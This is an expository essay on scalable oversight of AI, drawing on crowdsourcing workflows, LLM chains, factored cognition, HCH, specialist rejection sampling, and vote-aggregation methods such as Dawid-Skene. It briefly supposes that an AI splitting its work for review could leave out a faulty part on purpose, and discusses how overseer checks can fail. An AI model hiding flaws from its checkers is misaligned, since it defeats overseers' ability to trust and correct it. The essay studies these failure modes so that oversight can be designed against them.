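Turkomatic let crowd workers plan the work themselves, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*. One worker divided a task into simpler ones, another judged how much each was worth, and any piece that was still too big was divided again. Workers often wrote poor instructions for one another. The resulting errors spread to later tasks, and some tasks looped endlessly. The requester could watch for these problems and step in, and workers could call for help with a "panic button".

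Turkomatic's requester usually knew what a good result would look like, but an overseer may not. This matters if an AI divides up its own work for people to check. The checkers would have to review the division as well as the pieces, since the AI could leave out the faulty part, by mistake or on purpose.

### Plans that have to change

Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017) that better planning will not solve these problems. Allen and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that complex work requires people to adapt as they go, and that existing crowdsourcing processes do not let them adapt enough. The difficulty comes from defining the work in advance, which is also what makes crowd pipelines useful. Bernstein (2017) explains in slides that software can assign, check and combine small pieces of work because someone has already divided the job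 into separate actions and defined them all. But in open-ended work such as designing a product, people discover what needs doing only after they have begun.

In a pipeline for building an app, one worker might test an early version and learn that customers do not want the main feature, which three other workers are already building. Unless the pipeline's designer expected this, the tester has no way to stop them, and the software will keep paying for the feature until it is finished. The designer can add a step for cancelling features, but that will not help with other problems the designer did not foresee.

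One response was flash teams, groups of experts from online marketplaces with defined roles, such as designer or programmer, and agreed inputs and outputs for each step. According to Bernstein's slides, such teams could improve an interface but not yet design a product, and could build quick prototypes but not yet engineer finished software. Flash organisations went further by letting workers create new tasks and recruit other people during the project. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that finding someone took a median of 14 minutes with light screening and 15 hours with stricter screening. They add that some users found so much flexibility frustrating, and they count flash organisations among the crowd systems too complex for widespread use.

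The argument against fixed workflows is mainly about producing things, and it is weaker when people check something already finished. A finished program does not change while reviewers read it, so a developer can list the checks in advance. But good reviewers also follow up their suspicions. Someone who sees an odd line in one file may want to look at another file assigned to somebody else. A pipeline that forbids this saves reading time, but it may prevent the one person who noticed a problem from confirming it.

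Splitting work also limits skilled people. In the 2015 reprint of the Soylent paper, Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that Find-Fix-Verify makes it hard for an especially good worker to make large changes. This limit is part of how the method protects the text from the worst editors. The tradeoff is sensible if any competent reader can do the job, but poor if only one overseer in fifty understands the work.

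### Language models in the workers' place

By 2023, researchers were building similar pipelines in which large language models (LLMs) did the workers' jobs. In these pipelines, called LLM chains, the output of one model call becomes part of the input to the next. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, and found that the chains were often simpler. Nine of the chain papers used only a plain sequence of steps, compared with one of the crowd papers. The crowd papers also made more use of repeated attempts, discussion and separate checking steps.

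Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then rebuilt three crowd workflows with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. The first was Soylent's text shortener, and the second was Cascade, the categorization method that Alloy's creators had used for comparison. In the third, Mechanical Novel, workers repeatedly suggest and make changes to a short story. The figures for the model are averages. The crowd figures come from the original studies, and the Cascade study used different material.

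| Workflow | Calls to the model | Time with the model | Time with a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 43 hours for three sets of items |
| Soylent | 127 | Under 2 minutes | 44 to 489 minutes a paragraph |
| Mechanical Novel | 2,398 | 24 minutes | Not reported |

The chains took far more time and computing than a single request to the same model, and their benefits depended on the task. When the researchers asked the model to sort a whole list at once, 84% of its attempts left items out, and across 129 attempts it added 51 items that were not on the list. The Cascade chain left none out and could not add any, because ordinary software kept the list and gave the model one item at a time. The categories contained about as many mistakes with either method.

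Crowd voters preferred the chain's stories to those from a single request by 137 to 63 on originality. The chain's 112 to 88 lead on overall quality could be chance, and it did slightly worse on coherence and plot. Some stories revealed the same information several times, and one had an unexplained jump in time and place. The shortened texts also contained abrupt transitions, as Soylent's had with human workers, so replacing the people did not remove the faults that come from editing the parts separately.

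Models also needed checks that people had not needed. Soylent's human workers knew without being told that a shortened sentence should be shorter and that a quotation should keep its wording. The model could get both wrong, and it sometimes picked out phrases that were not in the text. The researchers wrote simple code to test for all three faults, and they recommend code over another model call whenever a fault is definite enough for code to detect. A change in meaning is not definite enough, and the model remained poor at judging whether an edit had caused one. That judgment is half of what Soylent's Verify stage asks people to do.

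A bigger difference is that ten workers are ten different people, while ten calls to one model differ mostly because it picks its words partly at random. In the story workflow, the model kept proposing the same vague improvements, such as adding more detail. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed earlier suggestions for it to avoid, it seemed to repeat them even more. They got variety by generating many suggestions and using separate calls to reject repeats and other unsuitable ones, which discarded nearly half. They did not systematically test how varied the model's answers were, but the difference matters for any rule that counts agreement. A sentence marked by two of ten strangers probably has something wrong with it, but two of ten calls to one model may mark the same sentence only because the model tends to make that choice.

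Soylent's ban on voting for one's own work is hard to enforce for the same reason. Even a new call to the model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the call that wrote the edit. The studies in the review disagree about how much this matters. In some, a model that checked its own answers became more accurate. In others, models tended to keep their answers even when they were wrong, and a model judging a debate was more likely to favor a debater that ran on the same model. Among other remedies, the review suggests using a different model as the checker.

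The great advantage of models is that calls are cheap and immediate. The Cascade chain compared items with categories one pair at a time, which accounts for most of its 18,898 calls. The story chain wrote a version for each combination of suggested changes, so that a user could tick and untick changes and read the result. Few requesters could have paid people to write twenty versions of a story and then used only one. Designs in which workers recruit others also become practical. In AutoGen, a 2023 framework for conversations among models, the model in charge brings in another worker by making another call, while a flash organisation might have waited 15 hours for a new worker.

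Some obstacles in these experiments were specific to models of that period. The researchers changed two of the workflows, Soylent and Mechanical Novel, partly to keep each request short enough for the model to read, but later models accept much longer texts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected that instructions for more powerful models might also need less splitting.

Better models also change the reason for splitting work. Requesters split tasks because no cheap worker could or would do the whole job. If one model can write an entire program, nobody needs to divide up the writing, but the person responsible for the program still cannot read all of it. The work then has to be split so that people can check it. This is the idea behind factored cognition, a proposal to answer a hard question by breaking it into many small ones that different people or models handle separately. Soylent's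 workers could judge a small edit because they could read the paragraph around it, but factored cognition needs small questions that people can judge even when they cannot judge the work as a whole.

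## Splitting the oversight of an AI into small judgements

Ought, a research organisation that wanted machine learning to support human reasoning, began testing factored cognition with volunteers in 2018. It hypothesised that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into easier sub-tasks that are self-contained and interpretable.

A cognitive task is one whose result is information, such as an analysis of a dataset. A sub-task is self-contained if a person can solve it without knowing what the larger task is. For example, someone could help with a physics problem by solving an equation, without knowing that the equation comes from physics.

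In factored cognition, the contributors divide the task themselves, even though none of them works on it for long. In ordinary crowdsourcing, the split is the designer's job. For example, researchers who understood the whole job designed Find-Fix-Verify in advance. Contributors to a factored task also have less chance to build expertise, because they may have only a few minutes, whereas a regular Wikipedia editor may spend years on one subject.

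These restrictions suit a plan for training AI to imitate careful human work, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of what people do in ten minutes but hardly any of what one person does in ten years. If people can build good answers to hard questions out of ten-minute pieces of work, a model that has learned only those pieces could build such answers too.

### A person who consults copies of the same person

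HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment that takes this plan to its limit. A person answering a question can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a scanner might ask one copy how many patients need it and another what it would cost to run, then combine their answers, so nobody has to follow the whole investigation.

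Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to approximate HCH through training. The developer starts with a model that imitates a person working for a short time. In the amplification step, a person splits a harder question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their answers. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The new model replaces the old one and the cycle repeats.

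Each cycle adds roughly one level to the tree of people that the model imitates. With two sub-questions per person, ten cycles produce a model that imitates 2,047 people. The training supervisor only has to judge one split at a time. The final model's safety depends on whether HCH would give trustworthy answers and whether the model reproduces them.

If each of the 2,047 people in the tree independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the chance of a correct answer is about one in a billion (0.99^2047). Giving each sub-question to three copies and taking the majority answer would keep the error rate near 1.1%, however deep the tree became. But the tree would grow to about 73 million people, and the copies' errors would have to be independent, which is unlikely for copies of one person or model.

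### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, in which programmers took turns at puzzles from the website Project Euler. These puzzles require a mathematical idea and a working program. One example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to add to a shared page of notes and a shared program. A new player who had seen none of the earlier work then took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

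The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. Most of the relays were short, so this comparison may overstate their inefficiency. Ought's interim count of 281 turns works out at about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, so many groups stopped before they had used as much time as one person might have needed.

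The longest relay had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a single line of code. The line recorded "false" instead of "true" for a number's first digit, and the mistake was still there at the last turn. Together the players spent nearly seven hours on the problem, but each had at most ten minutes to understand the program and search it for errors. Even a large number of overseers could miss a bug in the same way if they checked a long program in short turns.

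Players did best when the notes gave them a clear next step. A player who found a request for a fast test of whether a number is prime could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Others opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Ought found that it helped when players spent part of their turn preparing the next player's work, wrote tests for each sub-problem and kept a list of tasks that were ready to do.

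Ought regarded Relay as an exploratory experiment. Most players had little practice at working this way, and some could not have solved the problems alone, so it is hard to blame the failures on splitting the work. Ought also did not rigorously compare relay with people working normally. The results show that inexperienced strangers probably do worse in relay, but a practised team with an agreed method might do much better.

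Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, software that arranges questions in a tree like HCH's. Seven to ten people took part each time. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the groups finished only a few.

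The time pressure may have made the task needlessly hard. Ought later preferred to limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". An overhead of six times or more would rule out most uses of human workers, but it matters less with models that are cheap to run.

### Honest workers and an unsafe whole

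A natural argument for HCH's safety is that it is like a very large Mechanical Turk whose workers all mean well, think in ordinary human concepts and write messages that other people can read. The system as a whole should therefore reason in a human way and respect human values.

Well-meaning workers might still hand control to a process that none of them understands, on purpose or by accident. For example, Ought built software for answering questions through sub-questions, and Derek Elkins, an engineer there, used it to run programs in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. He did this by asking what expressions evaluate to. Once people had worked through two small examples, the software could evaluate every later expression without them, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. A crowd that answers small questions can therefore run any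 program, including a harmful one, even if every worker answers honestly.

Anyone making a better argument for safety has to explain how the splits were designed. Suppose a team of AI safety researchers wrote down 100 million questions that they believed covered all human reasoning. For each question, they would write the sub-questions to ask and a short program for combining the answers. The "human" in HCH would then be a lookup table, and people could examine it, test it and perhaps prove things about it to find out whether it was safe.

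Such a table would be too large to write, so the researchers might instead write a manual and train workers to follow it. A trained worker could apply the manual to questions its writers never listed, just as an interpreter can translate millions of sentences that nobody has listed. The researchers would monitor the work and experiment with the instructions. Safety would then depend mostly on the researchers' preparation and less on the workers' good intentions.

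This brings back the requester who designs the workflow in advance. A lookup table requires researchers to first find and solve every problem in how a system should reason. Part of HCH's appeal was that it avoided this by letting the system learn sound reasoning from people. Workers with a manual are more flexible than a lookup table, since they can recognise and answer a misspelt question, but they cannot notice much else when they see only a few lines at a time. Small differences in how people understand words could also add up as answers pass through the tree. Definitions and worked examples in the manual would reduce this problem if its writers foresaw which words would cause trouble.

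### Whether hard problems split at all

A more basic doubt is whether people can divide hard problems into small pieces at all. Sceptics of factored cognition point out that companies often fail at this despite strong incentives to do it well. Most people in a large bureaucracy are trying to help, but the organisation can still perform badly because explaining one part of the work to the people doing another part is slow and loses information.

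Members of a ten-person engineering team may explain things to one another until they all understand much of the project. They need that shared knowledge because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and nobody will see this if the people working on the laser never talk to the people working on the algorithm. Replacing the ten engineers with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would only make such solutions harder to see.

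Markets and assembly lines show that people can split some problems very well. But a general method for overseeing AI has to work on nearly every hard problem, and one part that nobody can split may spoil the whole answer.

Persuasive falsehoods are another danger. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some striking claim. The people above will pass it on if they find it convincing, whether or not it is true. A large enough tree will produce many such claims, and those that reach the top will be exceptionally persuasive even if everyone who passed them on was honest. Letting workers run experiments would help, since a test can show that a convincing claim is false.

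Defenders of factored cognition reply that HCH lacks much of what makes bureaucracies fail. Employees have careers and rivalries, while copies of one model presumably share the same goals. Economists' explanations of inefficient firms depend heavily on people wanting different things. The sceptics answer that start-ups of about 20 people with a shared goal still struggle to coordinate. Even when colleagues are completely honest, it is hard to know how much time and effort a request will take them.

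The low cost of copies is a stronger point in HCH's favour. A developer can add as many coordinators as the work needs and has to work out a good procedure only once, because every copy can follow it, whereas a company has to teach the procedure to each employee. Sceptics accept this advantage but want to see such procedures succeed with people before anyone relies on them. Size is a weaker argument. A hundred rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would imitate about 2^100 people, who might use strategies that no real organisation can, but existing bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

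Most of this evidence is about producing work. Overseeing it is easier in one respect, because a single sub-question that exposes a serious flaw is enough to reject an answer. But to approve an answer, the overseers need a set of sub-questions that would together have exposed any serious flaw. Choosing that set takes much of the overall understanding that splitting the judgement was supposed to make unnecessary.

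### From book summaries to selective checking

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each summary by reading only the text that went into it, so they could give feedback without reading the whole book. Xu and colleagues cite this as an early demonstration that the principles of factored cognition can work on a realistic task.

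Books suit the method because they are easy to split by page order. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this kind of decomposition as meant for tasks that are easy to divide. Even in a book, a passage summary may leave out a detail that becomes important two hundred pages later, such as a glove that the murderer dropped. The person who judges that summary has no reason to object, and the people who judge the later summaries never read about the glove.

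Researchers have since looked more closely at which sub-tasks people should handle. One option is to apply confidence routing to individual sub-tasks, but confident errors then go unchecked, as they do when whole answers are routed. In 2026, Feng and colleagues instead asked people which sub-tasks they would give to an AI and trained models to imitate those choices, as Xu and colleagues describe.

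Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 that splitting a question can also make a model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. Shi and colleagues, who review that result, warn that splitting can fail when sub-tasks are vague or lose context they need. As of October 2026, they considered it an open question which tasks are worth splitting and how to make sure the pieces still test what the overseer cares about.

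### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Yin and colleagues divide the overseers by expertise instead of splitting the task. Their method is for questions that no single specialist can answer, but where each specialist can rule out answers from their own field. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be certain that the illness is not a heart disease. One such rejection gives little information about what the patient has, but hundreds of them can show how often an AI's diagnoses are right.

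Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, with a different specialist responsible for each answer. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. The chance of a yes is 1 in *K* for every question, so the questions that receive a no are a fair sample of the whole set.

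Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, and *q* the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones, so it matches the AI's answer with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − 1/(*K* − 1)) = (*A* + *K* − 2) / (*K* − 1)

and solving for the accuracy gives

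*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and *q* = 0.9, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The AI chose the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, and each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being that option, so the AI must be wrong about 30% of the time. Using the uncorrected 90% as its accuracy would be very misleading, since an AI that was always wrong would still avoid the ruled-out option two-thirds of the time.

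A rejection carries less information than a full answer. For an equally precise estimate, the developer needs

1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*

rejections in place of each full answer, which is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9, in this example. With 100 full answers the estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and with 100 rejections it has one of 9.0. It would take about 386 rejections to get back to 4.6.

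#### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists, so their experiments test the arithmetic but not expert judgement. They gave small OpenAI models multiple-choice questions and estimated the models' accuracy from 300 full answers or 300 rejections (120 of each for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions). The ranges in the table show the variation across three runs.

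| Questions | Options | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from full answers | Estimate from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 1.7 | 77.0% ± 12.5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.4 | 92.7% ± 1.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 1.7 | 59.2% ± 3.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 3.9 | 48.4% ± 10.8 |

Rejections worked well on MedQA, where there were few options and the model was usually right. With ten options, they were too noisy to be much use in the quantity collected. Combining a few full answers with many rejections, with more weight on the more precise estimate, usually reduced the noise.

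The method worked poorly on a set of 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to name each company's industry from a list of 16. The estimate of the model's accuracy was 19.4% from full answers and 10.8% from rejections alone, and the second estimate had a standard error of about 16 points. At 20% accuracy, the formula requires 71 rejections to replace each full answer, but the experiment supplied only 15. On medical abstracts the two estimates were close, at 70.4% from full answers and 68.8% from rejections.

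Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for better ways to arrange calls to a language model, recording each arrangement's score. With scores based only on rejections, they found arrangements that beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical abstracts. The researchers tried both *q* and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better, which probably overstates the results a little.

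With the corrected accuracy instead of *q* as its score, ADAS did better on the medical abstracts (67.8% compared with 61.6%) but worse on GPQA (42.4% compared with 47.2%). Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which the correction amplifies. But the correction only rescales *q*, so it cannot change which of two arrangements scores higher on the same rejections. Luck in the search, or how the programs respond to the size of a score, may explain much of the difference.

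#### When the method applies

A developer who wants to assess a single AI can ask only the specialist responsible for the option that the AI chose. A yes means the AI was right and a no means it was wrong, so one question is as useful as a full answer. In the four-option example, the developer would need about 2.25 random questions to match that, even when also counting the yeses. But random questions do not depend on any particular AI's answers, so the developer can reuse the results to score thousands of candidate systems, as the search programs did, and the specialists get no hint of what the AI said.

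Either way, the list of options has to include the right answer. If it doesn't, every specialist correctly says no and the AI is always wrong, but the formula still gives it an accuracy of 1/*K*, or 25% with four options. Many outputs that need oversight, such as programs and research plans, have no list of options.

Yin and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes create one. When a large online service fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the bug is in theirs. But if the failure comes from how two components interact, every engineer may sincerely report that their component is fine.

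Each option also needs its own specialist. If a rare disease has none, the developer cannot ask about it, and the ruled-out options are no longer a random sample of the wrong ones. An AI whose errors mostly involve such diseases will then look more accurate than it is. Specialists' fields can also overlap, and two specialists may each assume that a case belongs to the other.

Finally, the rejections have to be right. If specialists reject the correct option 10% of the time, then with four options, an AI that is right 70% of the time would appear right 64% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time would appear right only 89% of the time. As the AI improves, a larger share of its measured errors are the specialists' mistakes.

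Specialists can also accept a wrong option because it resembles cases they know. If they accept 30% of the AI's wrong answers when asked about them, and make no other mistakes, the AI with 70% accuracy appears to have 78%. This error is more dangerous for oversight because it hides the AI's most plausible mistakes. Asking several specialists about the same option would help only if they did not all find the same wrong answers convincing.

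## Combining many unreliable verdicts

One reviewer can be fooled, so an obvious precaution is to ask several and combine their verdicts. Crowdsourcing has relied on this from the start, and much of the theory predates the internet.

### Majority vote

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Suppose five such reviewers read everything without conferring, and the developer rejects any answer that at least three of them flag. If their errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a wrong answer is

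10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 ≈ 0.84

For a right answer, the same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 is less than 0.9%. The five reviewers therefore catch about 42 of the 50 errors and raise about 8 false alarms, while one reviewer catches 35 and raises 95. Of the answers the developer keeps, about 0.9% are wrong, down from 1.7% with one reviewer. Using five reviewers takes 5,000 readings instead of 1,000.

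Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters make errors independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98% of the time.

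Being right more than half the time on average is not enough for oversight. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a conditional version of the theorem, in which voters must be right more than half the time in each possible situation. A juror, for example, must meet that standard both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The reviewers in the example meet this condition. But suppose cautious reviewers flag 40% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Each is right about 95% of the time, because most answers are right, yet a majority of five catches only 32% of the errors. One reviewer alone would catch 40%, and a majority of 101 would catch about 2%.

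Adding voters therefore makes the vote less likely to catch any error that most reviewers miss. The developer can catch more of these errors by requiring fewer flags to reject an answer. If two flags out of five are enough, the cautious reviewers catch 66% of the errors and raise only three or four false alarms. The best threshold depends on how often the reviewers make each kind of mistake.

### Weighted votes

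Reviewers also differ from one another, and a better reviewer should count for more. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset, and a reviewer picks the correct one with probability *p*, whichever it is. A vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*). When the reviewers' errors are independent, the developer can multiply these factors together, or equivalently add their logarithms. The best rule is therefore a vote in which each reviewer has the weight

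*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. A single 90% reviewer therefore outweighs five 60% reviewers who all disagree with them, whose weights total 2.03. In that case, the single reviewer has only a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth opponent would reverse the result. A reviewer who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

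When reviewers have different error rates for right and wrong answers, a flag and a pass need separate weights. In the running example, a flag adds ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, to the case against an answer, and a pass subtracts ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. The case starts at ln(50/950), or −2.94, because few answers are wrong. With three flags and two passes, an answer is 67% likely to be wrong, and with two flags and three passes, only 9%. A simple majority is therefore the right rule for these reviewers, but for the cautious ones, two flags out of five make an error 83% likely.

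The developer has to estimate how accurate each reviewer is. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) does this using a comparatively small set of images that experts have labelled. It then chooses which other images to send to non-experts, so that as many labels as possible reach a given level of confidence. This method works only if experts can supply the answers, and they often cannot for the hardest AI outputs.

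### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Doctors had a similar problem with patient records, where several observers may record different things and nobody knows the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Much of the later research on combining crowd labels builds on their method. In the basic form that Wortman Vaughan gives, it has four steps:

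1. Guess the answer to each item by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and work out how often each worker makes each kind of error.
3. Treat these error rates as correct, and work out the most likely answer to each item with a weighted vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Each worker's error rates form a table, often called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. In the running example, the reviewer's table has 90% and 10% in the row for right answers, and 30% and 70% in the row for wrong ones. With ten categories the table has 100 entries, so it can show that a worker often mistakes category 3 for category 8 but rarely does the reverse.

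In this small example, five reviewers, A to E, judge ten answers as right (R) or wrong (W). To keep the example simple, each reviewer has a single accuracy.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | R | R | R | R | W |
| 2 | R | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| 3 | R | W | R | R | R | R | R |
| 4 | R | R | W | W | R | R | R |
| 5 | W | W | R | W | R | W | W |
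| 6 | R | R | R | W | W | R | R |
| 7 | W | W | R | W | W | W | W |
| 8 | R | R | R | W | R | R | R |
| 9 | W | W | W | W | R | W | W |
| 10 | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

A and B each agree with the majority on eight answers out of ten, so each gets an estimated accuracy of 80% and a weight of 1.39. C, D and E each agree with it on seven, so each gets a weight of 0.85. On answer 1, A and B have a combined weight of 2.77 against 2.54 for the other three, which reverses the verdict. The other nine verdicts stay the same.

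In the next round, A and B each match the new verdicts on nine answers, and the others each match them on six. The weights become 2.20 and 0.41, so A and B win on answer 1 by 4.39 to 1.22. No verdict changes, so the procedure stops.

The estimated chance that answer 1 is wrong has risen from 56% to 96% without any new votes, because the simple version treats a 56% guess as a fact when it re-estimates the reviewers' accuracies. A more careful version keeps the probabilities, so A and B get only 56% of the credit for answer 1. In that version, the estimate rises from 56% to 76% after another round and to 89% after one more. Dawid and Skene described their algorithm as "slow but sure". A real application needs many more than ten answers to tell an 80% reviewer from a 70% one.

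### Why agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem strange that a requester can measure accuracy without knowing any answers. The reason is that people who know the truth agree with one another, while people who guess agree with others only by chance. If two reviewers with accuracies *p* and *q* make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

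Three reviewers form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with C 58% of the time. The left-hand sides are then 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*p* − 1)^2 = 0.64 for A, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 60% for C.

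The square root could also be negative. In that case A and B are right 10% of the time, C is right 40% of the time, and every verdict is the reverse of the truth. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so the requester needs an assumption to choose between them. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, pick the solution in which the reviewers' average accuracy is above one half. That assumption is usually safe for photographs of trees, but it would select the wrong solution for a kind of AI error that fools most reviewers.

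The procedure can also get stuck. Each round makes the votes more probable under the estimated error rates, but the procedure may end at a local maximum, as a draft passed from worker to worker can. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) avoid this with a better starting point. They divide the workers into three groups and roughly estimate everyone's error table from the pattern of agreement among the groups. They prove that even one round of re-estimation from there comes close to the best any method can achieve. The procedure can also get stuck on an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, which later rounds cannot change. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate a little away from both ends.

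### When a plain majority is safer

Gao and Zhou compare Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in two extreme cases. In one, a few workers are always right and the rest guess. With 100 such experts among 10,000 workers, the guesses outweigh the experts' votes and make the majority wrong about 16% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method can identify the experts because they always agree with one another, and its error rate falls towards zero very quickly as the crowd grows.

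In the other case, half the workers are 80% accurate on one type of item and guess on a second type, and the other half do the opposite. Suppose five chemists and five biologists review 1,000 answers, of which 970 are about chemistry. The chemists look 79% accurate overall and the biologists 51%, so the chemists get nearly all the weight. On the 30 biology answers, the weighted verdict depends mostly on chemists who are guessing, so it is right about half the time. A simple majority of all ten would be right about 84% of the time on both subjects, counting ties as half right.

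The weighted vote is still more accurate overall in this example, at about 93%, because it is so accurate on chemistry. A developer who looked only at the total would prefer it and miss that it no longer provided a check on biology. Estimating accuracies separately for each subject would help, as long as the developer knows which subjects matter and has enough items in each.

Wortman Vaughan reports a comparison of 17 algorithms in which different ones did best on different datasets, but Dawid and Skene's original method was fairly robust across them.

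### Items that are harder than others

The basic method assumes that a worker is equally likely to err on every item with the same true answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, drop this assumption. In their model, GLAD, the chance that a worker labels an image correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the worker's skill and *β* is the easiness of the image. For a worker with a skill of 1, an image with *β* = 3 gives a 95% chance of a correct label, and one with *β* = 0.2 gives 55%. The software estimates the skills, the easiness of each image and the labels together, by the same kind of back-and-forth as Dawid and Skene's. The workers need not be human, so GLAD can combine the votes of people and software.

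In a simulation with 50 workers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good workers to bad as 25 to 1. A majority vote would almost never be wrong in such a crowd, so the ratio was presumably reversed, with 25 bad workers for every good one.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, a task that is difficult even for trained experts. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78% of the photographs and majority voting matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile as not genuine would have matched 64%.

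In GLAD, making an item harder lowers a competent worker's accuracy towards chance but never below it, so the model cannot represent an item that skilled people usually get wrong. If most of them approve a persuasive but false proof, GLAD will label the proof correct.

### How many judgements to buy

More votes cost more money, so a requester wants to know how many are enough. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, show that the number of judgements needed per task, for an error rate of at most *ε*, grows in proportion to

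(1/*q*) × ln(1/*ε*), where *q* is the average of (2*p* − 1)^2 over the crowd

*q* is 0.64 if everyone is 90% accurate but only 0.04 if everyone is 60% accurate, so each task needs about 16 times as many judgements in the second case. A crowd in which 4% of people are always right and the rest guess also has a *q* of 0.04. By comparison, cutting the error rate of the combined answers from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of judgements needed.

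Karger and colleagues prove that choosing each worker's tasks based on the answers so far cannot reduce the cost given by the formula by more than a constant factor. One of the two assumptions behind this result is that workers come and go, so a requester who has found a good one may never see them again. A developer whose overseers are employees or AI models can keep using the best of them, and Karger and colleagues expect tracking workers to be very valuable where it is possible.

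The other assumption is that all tasks are equally hard. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) studies tasks of differing difficulty, where it makes more sense to adapt the number of judgements to each task. Suppose workers are 90% accurate on half the tasks and 60% accurate on the rest. A requester who buys the same number of judgements for every task has to buy as many for the easy tasks as the hard ones need. If the requester could stop early on the easy tasks, the total number of judgements would fall by nearly half.

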